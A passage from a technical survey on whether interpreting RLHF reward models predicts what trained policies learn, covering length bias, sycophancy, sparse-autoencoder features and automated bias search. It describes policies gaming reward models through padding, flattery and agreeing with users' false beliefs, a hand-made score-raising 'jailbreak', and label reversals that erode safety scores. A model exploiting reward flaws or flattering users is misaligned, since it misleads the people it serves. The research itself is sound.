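# Whether interpreting a reward model predicts what a policy trained against it learns

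## Reward models, policies and what a forecast would have to say

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers collect comparisons in which a person, or sometimes another model, picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. They fit a second network, the reward model (sometimes called a preference model), to those choices, so that it gives any prompt and response a score meant to represent human preference. Then they train the language model, called the policy, to produce responses that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method as part of a longer sequence called post-training, which also includes imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result.

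A reward model only approximates what people want. If it rewards padding or flattery, training pushes the policy to produce more of it, and developers often discover this from the finished policy. But researchers can inspect the reward model before the policy is trained. They can edit thousands of responses and measure how the scores change. They can also look inside the network for parts that respond to recognizable properties of the text, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the network's activations as a sum of a few features. The practical motive, according to Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, is that developers who find a bad preference at this stage can fix it earlier in the pipeline. That helps only if the policy learns the preferences that researchers can see in the reward model.

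### From pairs of responses to a score

The usual model of preference goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. Each response has a score r, and the probability that a judge picks response a over response b depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

A gap of zero means that a wins half the time, a gap of 1 means that it wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 about 95%. To train the reward model, developers take each pair in the dataset, compute the probability that the current scores assign to the judge's actual choice, and adjust the network to reduce the negative logarithm of that probability. This loss is large for confident mistakes and almost zero for pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

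A reward model is nearly always a slightly modified language model. In the standard design, as Lambert describes it, developers add a linear layer, called the scalar head, that converts the model's internal state at the last token of the response into a single number. Most developers train for one pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it also leaves the best policy unchanged. An interpreter can therefore sensibly interpret only differences in score between responses to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues use such differences to measure the effect of an attribute, which is a describable property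 that a response has or lacks, such as bold text. They have another language model rewrite responses so that the attribute appears and as little else as possible changes, then average the change in reward over many pairs of original and rewritten responses. They call this average the bias strength. They define a reward model bias as an attribute that has positive bias strength but that people do not want, and they use a strong language model's judgments in place of people's.

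### Training a policy against the score

The policy starts as a copy of a model that can already follow instructions. This starting point is the reference policy. Training that did nothing but maximize the score would carry the policy off toward whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate, so the standard objective subtracts a charge for moving away:

(average reward of the policy's responses) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

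A response's log-ratio is the log of how much more probable it is under the policy than under the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses. A response that has become ten times as probable has a log-ratio of about 2.3, so its penalty is about 2.3β. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto one high-scoring answer.

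Most training of policies against reward models uses one of two algorithms. One is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses from the current policy and raises or lowers the probability of each token depending on whether the result was better or worse than a separate value network predicted. PPO clips the updates so that one batch cannot change the policy much.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to the same prompt instead of using the value network. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines the credit for each response as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

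The division matters for forecasting because it discards the reward's scale, so doubling every reward leaves the credit unchanged. A bias of 0.5 therefore has a larger effect when other differences between responses are small. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026), which predicts the result of training by combining the log-ratios of existing policies, notes that some of its own GRPO and DPO recipes discard the reward's scale in this way. Its policies ended up about equally far from the reference policy whatever reward they had trained on.

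Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model without training the policy. The developer draws N responses from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, so only the ranking of the scores matters.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a reward equals β times the log-ratio for its best policy, plus a constant for each prompt. They substitute this expression for the score in the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy directly on the preference pairs. The implicit reward forms along with the policy, so there is no reward model to interpret before training.

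### The case of length

Writing longer answers is the best-documented behavior that policies have learned from reward models. Researchers had noticed for years that RLHF made answers longer, and mostly attributed this to the optimizer. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues traced it to the reward in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets: WebGPT (long answers with human labels), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues with synthetic preferences).

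| Dataset | Correlation of reward with length | Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | Share of reward gain unrelated to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The last column shows how much reward changed after training among responses of similar length, grouped into bins 20 tokens wide. On WebGPT, there was almost no gain within bins, so the policy had raised its score almost entirely by writing longer responses.

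They then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges were language models simulating human raters, which may themselves favour length. But picking the longest of eight samples gave even longer answers on these two datasets and won only 48% and 52% of the time, so length alone does not explain the result.

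The preference data favored longer responses only mildly. A rule that always picks the longer response matches the label in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data so that longer and shorter winners were equally common, the reward model's correlation with length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and PPO against it produced answers of 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model. In this case, a change in the reward model that was visible before any policy training accompanied a change in the policy, from lengthening answers to shortening them.

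The size of the correlation was a much worse guide. On RLCD, a data augmentation cut the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43, but the trained policy's answers went from 94 tokens to 112.

### Where training would end if it worked perfectly

The objective has an exact solution, which helps to explain why a reading of the reward can succeed at one thing and fail at another. Fix a prompt, and write π₀(y) for the probability of response y under the reference policy, π(y) for its probability under the trained one and r(y) for its reward. The task is to choose π so as to maximize

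Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

on the condition that the probabilities sum to one. The proof in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) takes a few lines. Add a multiplier λ for the condition, differentiate with respect to each π(y) and set the result to zero:

r(y) − β (log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Apart from the reward and the log-ratio, everything in this equation is the same for all responses. So log π(y) equals log π₀(y) plus r(y)/β plus a constant, and therefore

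π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective is concave, so this point is the maximum.

On this account, training reweights text the reference policy could already produce, so a response that was impossible at the start remains impossible. If two responses differ in reward by d, their relative odds change by a factor of exp(d/β), regardless of how else they differ.

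Nobody forecasts single responses, however. People want to know about attributes: whether the policy will use more bold text, or agree more often with users who are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the consequence for an attribute. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) Let p be the share of reference responses that have the attribute. Let M₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over those responses, and M₀ the same average over the responses that lack it. Summing the formula above over all responses with the attribute gives p × M₁ / Z, and summing over the rest gives (1 − p) × M₀ / Z. Divide one by the other and Z drops out:

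new odds = old odds × (M₁ / M₀)

Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 for some attribute, β is 0.1, and responses with and without the attribute do not otherwise differ. Training then multiplies the odds that a response has the attribute by exp(5), or about 148. If the attribute is present in 10% of reference responses, its odds rise from 1 to 9 before training to about 16.5 to 1 after, so it appears in about 94% of the trained policy's responses.

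If the attribute instead starts in one response per million, with the same reward model and the same β, its odds again rise 148-fold. It then appears in about 0.015% of responses, too few for any user to notice. An interpreter who looked only at the reward model would find an equally strong preference in both cases and so make the same forecast for both, and one of those forecasts would be badly wrong.

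Training can also make a feature more common even though the reward model penalizes it. Suppose the reward model subtracts 0.2 for a closing summary, and the reference policy writes summaries in 30% of its responses, always in its more careful ones, which earn 1.0 more for their substance. With β at 0.5, the penalty alone would cut the share of responses with summaries to about 22%. But responses with a summary score 0.8 higher overall, so their odds are multiplied by exp(1.6), about 5, and their share rises to about 68%.

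That last result depends on how strongly summaries correlate with care. If half of the responses without a summary are just as careful, they score highest of all, M₀ rises, and the share of responses with summaries reaches only about 34%. Lowering β to 0.1 reduces that share to about 10%, because strong optimization concentrates on the highest-scoring responses, which have no summary. The same reward model and reference policy can therefore make summaries more common under weak optimization and less common under strong optimization. Shapira and colleagues make the general point that the exponential average gives more weight to extreme scores as optimization pressure grows, so a small number of very high-scoring responses can reverse the direction of the change.

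### What goes into a forecast besides the reward

The examples show that bias strength differs from the quantity that determines how the policy changes. Bias strength, measured on edited pairs, isolates the attribute's own effect on the score. The policy's change depends on how responses with the attribute score as the reference policy writes them, including the effects of whatever tends to accompany the attribute. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues give a second definition of bias strength that reflects this, as the gap in average reward between responses that have the attribute and responses that lack it. They set it aside because responses with the attribute can be too rare to sample. Yet for weak optimization, the theory uses this gap to predict the change in the attribute's share, which is roughly p(1 − p) times the gap, divided by β.

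Edited pairs are still useful for showing what the reward model responds to, and so which preference a developer would have to repair. But a forecast made from them alone assumes that other attributes don't change along with the edited one.

The factor p(1 − p) accounts for the starting distribution. It is largest when the reference policy shows the attribute half the time, and close to zero when the policy almost always or almost never shows it. Wang and colleagues found that one leading open reward model often scores a response higher when it has three spaces between words. In the responses they sampled, the share with triple spacing rounded to 0.0%. The share was 33.1% for another bias they list, a line assuring believers in conspiracy theories that their vigilance is responsible. They concede that a policy might never learn some of the biases because such text is too far from what the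 reference policy writes. A measured rate of 0.0% is also too imprecise for the odds rule, since the true rate could be one in ten thousand or one in a billion. Multiplying the odds by 148 raises the first to about 1.5% and leaves the second negligible.

The optimizer matters because the formula describes an ideal end point. It assumes the policy can assign any probability to any response, but Hamidieh and colleagues point out that models with finite capacity and imperfect optimization may not reach that point. Sampling is a more basic obstacle. PPO and GRPO adjust the policy using responses it has produced, and an attribute that appears once in a million responses will be missing from nearly every batch. The policy may still learn the attribute indirectly, if training on something more common makes the attribute more frequent, but a forecast would then have to include that intermediate step.

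Best-of-N sampling limits how common an attribute can become, because the chosen response can have the attribute only if at least one of the N candidates has it. Suppose N is 16 and responses with the attribute always score highest. An attribute found in 10% of candidates would then appear in about 81% of chosen responses, which is the most it can reach. One found in one in a million candidates would appear in at most about 16 in a million chosen responses.

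A forecast therefore needs the reward, the distribution the policy starts from, and the optimizer with its settings. Interpreting the reward model supplies only the first of these.

### Four grades of prediction

Claims to have predicted what a policy learns differ widely in what they entail, so this section separates them into four grades.

The least demanding forecast lists which attributes will change. Such a list is informative only if it leaves some attributes out. An interpretation of the reward model that flags fifty preferences, of which the policy learns six, gives little help to a developer who must decide what to fix.

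A forecast should also give the *direction* of the change in behavior. Shapira and colleagues tested this for sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The researchers then applied best-of-N to samples from a different model. Sycophancy increased with N on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. The reward gap measured on one set of responses therefore predicted the direction of change in another. However, best-of-N only selects among responses and does not change the policy. A PPO-trained model in the same study was more sycophantic than its starting point, but that result combines all the prompts, so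 it does not test whether the direction differed between the two groups.

Predicting how much an attribute will change is harder. It requires knowing the attribute's starting rate, the effective β and which other attributes it tends to occur with, and GRPO's rescaling changes the effective β from prompt to prompt. A guess based on the reward model alone can be far off, as in the RLCD runs, where a weaker correlation between reward and length went with longer answers.

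The hardest thing to forecast is the onset of a flaw's exploitation, meaning the training step at which the policy's exploitation of the flaw passes a set threshold. Developers would like to know this because they might stop training before then. The formula for the best policy doesn't include training time. Lambert describes the familiar course of over-optimization, in which the reward keeps climbing while real quality peaks and then declines. He adds that a higher KL penalty reduces the damage at a given distance from the reference policy but may take more steps to reach that distance. Using this pattern to predict the onset for a particular flaw requires knowledge of the training run, which interpreting the reward model doesn't provide.

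### What would count as a test

Researchers should fix the forecast, the list of attributes and the measure of change before they train the policy. A reward model has many describable preferences and a trained policy differs from its starting point in many ways, so anyone who compares the two afterwards will find some that match.

There must also be a trained policy. Best-of-N sampling is easy to run and analyze, but Lambert notes that PPO typically moves much further from the reference policy. Some failures may appear only at that distance, where the reward model scores text unlike anything in its training data.

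A forecast based on a reward model also has to beat simpler forecasts. Singhal and colleagues report results for eleven PPO runs with ordinary or altered reward models, and in all eleven the sign of the correlation between reward and length matches the direction in which the policy's answer length changed. But answers grew longer in ten of the eleven, so someone who always guessed "longer" without looking at a reward model would have been wrong only on the balanced Stack run. That run is the only one in which examining the reward model would have improved the forecast.

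Other baselines that take little compute include the attribute's starting rate, the average reward gap computed from outputs alone, and a small trial run. Forecast accuracy also has an upper limit, because two training runs on the same reward do not give identical policies. Hamidieh and colleagues account for this by training on the target reward a second time and comparing their prediction error with the difference between the two runs. A forecast whose error is no larger than that difference is about as good as a forecast can be.

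## Reading a preference model's features and testing them causally

A reward model's score alone shows little about what produced it. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) looked inside one such model for properties of a text that raise or lower its score. The model has about 7 billion parameters and is a version of GPT-J, an open language model, trained on Anthropic's HH dataset, where each prompt comes with one chosen and one rejected response.

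Riggs and Brinkmann trained a sparse autoencoder on each of six layers, from layer 2 to layer 20, using about 125 million tokens of web text and HH dialogue. Each autoencoder learned about 32,000 features. Most of these did not affect the score, so the main task was to find the ones that did.

### Ranking the features

The direct way to test a feature is to ablate it, which means setting its activation to zero, running the rest of the network and measuring how the score changes. Doing this for 32,000 features on thousands of responses would take too much compute, so Riggs and Brinkmann began with an approximation called attribution patching. It computes the gradient of the score with respect to each feature's activation, which is how fast the score changes as the activation changes, and multiplies it by the activation to estimate the effect of removing the feature. One backward pass through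 the network gives this estimate for every feature. The estimate would be exact if the score changed linearly with the activation. Because it doesn't, they took gradients at four points between the original activation and zero.

They then ablated the 300 features with the largest estimates, one at a time, which took about a hundredth of the compute needed to ablate every feature. The top-ranked features therefore have a measured effect on the score.

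The shortcut can still miss features. *AtP* (2024) describes two ways attribution patching overlooks important components of language models. The gradient can be close to zero where an attention pattern is saturated, and large positive and negative effects can cancel. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a change, which can't be estimated by examining the changed component alone. Computing gradients at several points reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it.

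Riggs and Brinkmann narrowed the search further by using only the 2,000 pairs, out of about 155,000, in which the chosen and rejected responses differed most in score. They acknowledge that this leaves out many features that matter elsewhere in the dataset.

### Completions built from the features

One feature responds to the phrase "I don't know". Ablating it in a chosen response from HH raised the score from 4.79 to 6.02, while the score of the rejected response, where the feature was inactive, did not change. Riggs and Brinkmann then wrote a prompt to which "I don't know" was the intended answer. That answer scored −7.19, which was lower than the score for an irrelevant statement that Paris is the capital of France.

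Other features lowered the score for repeated text and for the parts of a web address, such as the slashes after "https:". Some features raised the score for thanks, for "No problem!" after a thank-you, and for admitting that the user is right.

They built what they call a "jailbreak" by taking a plain correct answer and adding text that would activate a positive feature. The "No problem!" feature activates only after an earlier "Thank you", so the added text included both phrases. An answer naming Paris as the capital of France scored higher with "Thank you. No problem!" attached, though the addition did not improve the answer. Conceding an error that nobody had made also raised the score for four different factual questions.

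If the features fully explained these gains, ablating them would return the padded answer to the plain answer's score. For the thank-you completions, ablating four features together did so for only two of the padded versions. For the concessions, ablating three features lowered the score but left much of the gain. Ablating the five strongest web-address features did not close the gap either.

The rest of the effect could come from several sources. The autoencoder may spread one property over several features. For repeated text, Riggs and Brinkmann found a second feature that responded to the punctuation after the repetition, and ablating both features closed most of the gap. Hand-written completions also differ in ways their author did not intend, and a missing full stop was enough to change the score. Some of the effect may come from parts of the activation that the autoencoder fails to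 reconstruct.

Features for film titles and famous names failed in a different way, because they ranked as important to the score but Riggs could not write completions that exploited them. A policy can change its score only by changing its text, so such a feature may matter in the reward model without being easy to exploit in training. More generally, it is often unclear what edit to the text would correspond to ablating one feature. Riggs and Brinkmann note, for example, that someone removing an exclamation mark has to decide whether to replace it with other punctuation.

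### Whether a tuned model would write such text

A commenter, nostalgebraist, who had counted strings in the HH training data, objected to the post. "https://" appears only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the chosen one in 199, while the counts for "I don't know" are 230 and 165. In pairs where only one response contains the string, a rule against web addresses would therefore agree with the label 83% of the time, and a rule against "I don't know" 58% of the time. The counts suggest how the model learned to score these strings low, but its training data also included many pairs in which such a rule gives the wrong answer.

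Nostalgebraist asked what the model does with those pairs. It might get them wrong. Other features might outweigh the crude one, or the crude feature might be active only under narrower conditions than its label suggests. The model might also give sensible scores to responses that an assistant tuned on HH could produce, and the hand-written completions might show only that it handles unfamiliar text badly.

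Riggs agreed that this was the most likely explanation for the thank-you completions because, as far as Riggs knew, the assistant in HH never thanks itself and then replies. Riggs also thought the model was poor. HH is inconsistent, GPT-J is a weak base model, and even on the HH data it was trained on, the average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses was only 1.36, which corresponds to about 80% confidence under the Bradley-Terry model.

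The objection is stronger for some features than for others. An assistant almost never writes "Thank you. No problem!" in the middle of an answer about France, so training could make that phrase many times more likely without anyone noticing. Web addresses and "I don't know" do occur in ordinary answers, so interpreting their features supports a forecast that a policy trained against this model should use both less often, unless the answers that contain them are better in other respects. The study didn't train a policy, so this forecast remains untested.

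Another commenter asked whether the autoencoder was needed, since developers already look through high-scoring responses, guess what they have in common, and edit some text to check. Riggs replied that features help isolate an effect. A person who shortens a response may also delete its final punctuation without noticing, and the active features would reveal the second change. The study did not compare the two methods. Wang and colleagues later automated the output-based search.

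### Splitting a score into contributions

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) is a software library that adapts interpretability tools from language models to reward models. It starts from the network's last step and relies on convenient algebra.

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a part called the MLP, which processes each position separately. Each of these components adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Write h for the total at the last token after the last layer. The scalar head holds a vector of weights w and a constant b, and the reward is

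r = w · h + b

The dot product w · h multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. Because h is a sum of component outputs, the reward is a sum too:

r = w · (embedding) + Σ [w · (attention output) + w · (MLP output)] + b

where the sum runs over the layers. Each term is one component's contribution to the score.

Take a toy model with two-dimensional activations, one early component and one late one. Let w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5.

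| Part | Output on preferred response | Contribution | Output on dispreferred response | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.5, 1) | 0 | (0.5, 1) | 0 |
| Early component | (1, 0) | 2 | (0.5, 1) | 0 |
| Late component | (2, 1) | 3 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Constant b | | 0.5 | | 0.5 |
| Total | (3.5, 2) | 5.5 | (2, 3) | 1.5 |

The preferred response leads by 4, and the table credits half of this lead to the early component and half to the late one.

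A sparse autoencoder gives a second way to split the score. It approximates h as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant vector. A feature with activation f and direction d contributes f × (w · d) to the score. Nadaf calls w · d the feature's reward alignment. It depends only on the weights, so it can be computed without running the model on any text. Suppose the toy autoencoder has a feature along (1, 0), with alignment 2, and another along (0, 1), with alignment −1. If their activations on the preferred response are 3.4 and 1.9, the reconstructed score is 6.8 − 1.9 + 0.5 = 5.4. The true score is 5.5, and the 0.1 difference is reconstruction error.

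This split works only for features of the final activation. The alignment of a layer 12 feature with w doesn't account for what later layers do to that feature. Riggs and Brinkmann found that their autoencoders were worst in the later layers, so their features were least reliable where the algebra works best. Nadaf lists the feature-level split as an experiment still to run.

### Attribution against patching

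Nadaf applied the component split to two open reward models built on 8-billion-parameter Llama models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM, using about 695 pairs per model from RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs. Contributions were concentrated at the end of the network. For both models, the last layer's MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs in each category reported.

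Nadaf used activation patching to test whether components with large contributions also have large causal effects. While the model scored the preferred response, Nadaf replaced one component's output with its output on the dispreferred response, and measured the causal effect as the change in reward. Patching all 64 components took about half an hour per pair, and Nadaf tested only the first pair in each of three categories. The comparison between contributions and causal effects therefore uses only three pairs per model, while the findings about contributions alone use the full dataset.

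The table gives the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if both put the components in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the highest attribution scores, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 units of reward. Patching the first layer's MLP had the largest effect, at 30.31, while patching the late MLPs had almost none.

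Both sides of that comparison look odd. Skywork's scores for the two responses in a helpfulness pair differ by 6.4 on average, so a patch that moves the reward by 30 does more than replace a good answer with a worse one. Early layers carry information about which word is at each position, and the two responses have different words at the same positions, so the patch probably gave the later layers garbled text.

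Nadaf attributes the small effect of the late MLPs to redundancy, with other paths compensating when one of them changes. But no layer comes after the last MLP to compensate for a change in it. In the toy model, swapping the late component's output changes the total to (2.5, 2) and the score to 3.5, a drop of 2, which equals the gap in its contributions. A real last MLP should behave the same way except for the final normalization, discussed below. The patching procedure suggests a simpler explanation. Responses differ in length, and the library copies activations only over the positions both share. If the dispreferred response is shorter, the patch never reaches the preferred response's last token, where the head reads, so patching the last MLP cannot change the score. If that happened in the pairs tested, the procedure accounts for part of the reported gap.

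Another weakness of the ArmoRM figures is that the contributions do not add up to the reward ArmoRM actually gives. ArmoRM scores 19 objectives and weights them differently for each prompt, so it has no single w, and Nadaf used the average of the 19 directions instead.

### Why an exact split can mislead about causes

Even a perfect patching test would often disagree with the split, because a contribution includes only what a component writes directly into the final total, while patching also includes the resulting changes in later components' outputs. Suppose the toy model's late component takes its input from the early one. Patching the early component then changes both outputs to their dispreferred values, and the score falls by the full 4, although the table lists the early component's contribution as only 2.

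McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) call these quantities the direct effect and the total effect in *The Hydra Effect*. They found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. Nadaf's pattern of late contributors and early causes therefore also appears outside reward models.

Redundancy can instead make patching miss components that matter. For example, two components might each be able to add 2 to the reward, with the second doing so only if the first has not. Attribution assigns 2 to the first and 0 to the second. Patching the first causes the second to supply the signal, so the reward stays the same, and patching the second changes nothing either. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. McGrath and colleagues observed a partial form of this when they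 ablated an attention layer in the middle of the network. Changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost output.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of the patch matters. Putting bad activations into a good run shows which components are necessary, but misses a component that has a backup. Putting good activations into a bad run shows which components are sufficient. In the example, this second method would find the first component but not its backup, because the backup adds nothing in the good run that could be restored. Nadaf's comparison only put bad activations into good runs. Heimersheim and Nanda also advise using pairs of texts that differ in one narrow respect when exploring, but preference pairs usually differ in many. *SteerRM* (2026) comes closer to this advice by generating pairs of responses with different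 formatting, which it uses to identify formatting features in a reward model and suppress them during scoring.

Normalization complicates this further, because the network divides the final activation by a measure of its overall size before the head computes the score. Suppose the components' contributions add up to 5 and one of them supplies 1. Removing that component would lower the score to 4 if the activation's size stayed the same. But if removing it also shrinks the activation by 10%, the network divides by a smaller number and the score is 4 / 0.9, or about 4.44. The score then drops by about 0.56 instead of 1, although no other component has changed its output. Removing a component can change the score even if its own contribution is zero. If it adds a large vector at right angles to w, and removing it shrinks the activation by 20%, the score rises from 5 to 6.25.

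Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of the compensation they measured after ablating attention heads. The same rescaling occurs with the normalization used in Llama models. It also limits the sense in which the contributions are "exact", because they add up to the reward only after each is divided by the size of that response's activation, which varies between responses. Nadaf's library omits this division from the contributions and accepts what the paper calls a small inconsistency.

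Nadaf's result does not overturn Riggs and Brinkmann's feature rankings, although the methods have similar names. Riggs and Brinkmann used attribution patching, which estimates a feature's total effect because it follows gradients through all the later layers. They also checked the leading candidates by ablation. Nadaf's result is a reason not to rely only on contributions measured at the head.

### A reward model made of features

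Another way to avoid the problem is to build a reward model that computes its score by adding up the contributions of individual features. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, cut a Llama model off at its middle layer, attached a sparse autoencoder there and trained a linear head on the features. With no later layers to compensate for a change and no final normalization, the reward is exactly the sum of each feature's activation times its weight. Changing one weight therefore changes the scores of only those responses in which that feature is active. When they multiplied the weight of a safety feature by a constant, the scores of safe answers to risky prompts rose and other scores hardly changed. The design did not reduce accuracy, as their 4-billion-parameter version scored 73.6 on the RewardBench 2 test, compared with 71.8 for an 8-billion-parameter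 Skywork model.

Each feature's weight is known exactly, but a forecast of behavior also depends on the feature's label, which is an interpretation. A language model wrote the labels after seeing text that activated each feature. It labelled one positively weighted feature "ethical considerations", but one of the three examples given for that feature is a stock closing line inviting further questions. If such lines activate the feature strongly, a policy could increase its reward by ending every answer with one.

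Different ways of interpreting the same model can also give opposite results. Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts from contrasting pairs of texts and compared them with Skywork's w. The agreement direction aligned most strongly with w, which suggests that Skywork rewards agreeing with the user. Yet in two hand-written comparisons, Skywork scored flattering agreement with a false claim well below an honest correction. Verbosity and confidence also aligned positively with w, but Skywork scored the longer or more confident text lower. Two or three comparisons per bias are too few to settle which interpretation is right. The directions are also doubtful, because confidence and hedging are near opposites but both aligned positively with w.

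Nadaf also tested the directions causally, by adding each one to the residual stream and recording the change in reward. For Skywork, the reward rose linearly for all six. But the slope was always between 2.8 and 3.0 times the alignment, which is what the head's arithmetic alone would produce if the added vector reached it almost unchanged. The test confirms that Skywork's score rises along the agreement direction, but it cannot show that more agreeable text would move the activation that way.

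### From a score to a policy

The introduction to *reward-lens* states that if a reward model encodes the wrong preferences, an optimized policy "inherits those preferences exactly, often amplified". "Exactly" and "amplified" are hard to reconcile, and Nadaf trained no policy to test either claim.

The claim holds in one sense. For the ideal policy described in the previous section, someone who knew β and the probabilities before and after training could recover all the reward model's preferences, including its penalty for slashes. But how often the trained policy uses web addresses also depends on the reference policy, and real training may stop well short of the ideal.

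The experiments with features and contributions support claims about scores on particular texts. Ablating the "I don't know" feature raised the score of one response by 1.23, and the result can be trusted for that response. But even a harmless rewording may change the result, and a policy in training produces new wordings at every step. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines features that make scores shift when a response is rephrased without a change in meaning.

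In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) used a reward model's features to choose which training labels to change. They identified 32 safety features in reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters by comparing activations on chosen and rejected responses. They then used these features to find the preference pairs that most strongly favored safe behavior, reversed the labels on 5% of the data and trained new reward models. In the larger model, the safety score on RewardBench fell from 94.9 to 75.1, while the chat score stayed at about 90. Reversing a random 5% left safety at 93.9. Reversing the pairs with the widest reward gaps cut safety to 81.1 but also cut chat to 54.5. Retraining therefore confirmed that the features could be used to find the labels on which the reward model's safety judgments depended. However, the experiment trained only reward models, which rank responses they are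 given, and not a policy, which has to generate its own.

Nadaf proposes an experiment to test whether interpreting a reward model predicts what a policy learns from it. Researchers would train a reward model while leaving one dimension of quality out of its evaluation, use the library to predict which dimension a policy will exploit, and then run PPO to see whether that dimension is the one that gets worse. Nadaf also leaves open whether removing a preference from the reward head would change what a policy learns.

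## Finding a reward model's biases from its outputs alone

Developers already looked for biases by hand, guessing at them from high-scoring responses and then editing text to check. Wang and colleagues automated this process. Their search needs only prompts, responses and scores, so it is the natural baseline for the feature-reading methods of the previous section. Reading activations is worth the extra effort only if it finds biases that the simpler search misses, or explains biases better.

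### Measuring one attribute

The search measures an attribute's bias strength, which is the average reward for responses with the attribute minus the average for matched responses without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges the same pairs. Each pair scores 1 if the judge prefers the response with the attribute, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise, and the average score is the attribute's judge win rate. Wang and colleagues call an attribute a bias if its bias strength is above zero and its win rate is below 0.5.

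All this assumes that the rewriting model changes nothing else. Its instructions are to preserve the original's length, style, tone and even mistakes. GPT-5-mini rated how minimal the edits were, and gave at least 95% of each rewriter's edits 9 or 10 out of 10. But some of the published examples look less minimal. Where the original response is just "I can't help with that", adding a sentence that recommends a mental health professional makes it several times longer. A reward model that penalizes curt refusals might score the longer version higher whatever the extra sentence contained. Adding an unrelated sentence of the same length instead would show how much of the gain in reward comes from the recommendation.

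### Proposing and refining candidates

Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging and requests for medical advice, and had language models generate prompts for each. They kept the topics narrow because a reward model's preferences can depend on what the user asks. In a check on formatting, turning text into lists raised the score by 2.30 on how-to questions and by 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts. Someone who tested only the broad mixture would have missed the effect on how-to questions.

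For each topic, six open language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model, the proposer, is shown several answers to a prompt in order of score and suggests attributes that might explain the order. Wang and colleagues reverse the scores first, so that the highest-scoring answers appear to be the worst and the proposer is primed to notice their shared faults. They also don't tell the proposer that the task concerns reward models, because it might then repeat biases described in its training data.

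The search starts from 64 candidate attributes per topic. GPT-5-mini edits a small batch of responses to add each attribute, and the search measures its bias strength and judge win rate. The search keeps the 16 candidates that best combine a high bias strength with a low win rate. A language model then writes four variations of each one, and the cycle repeats for five rounds in total. Wang and colleagues compared this with testing the same number of candidates, 320, in three rounds or all at once. Five rounds gave the best results, but Wang and colleagues ran each version only once.

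Wang and colleagues then tested the remaining attributes on new prompts, using three rewriters from different companies (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast). After statistical filtering, they removed by hand any duplicates and any attributes that people would not mind. In a last test on unseen prompts, each attribute had to show a significant result with at least two of the three rewriters, for both the reward model and the judge.

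### The biases of Skywork-V2-8B

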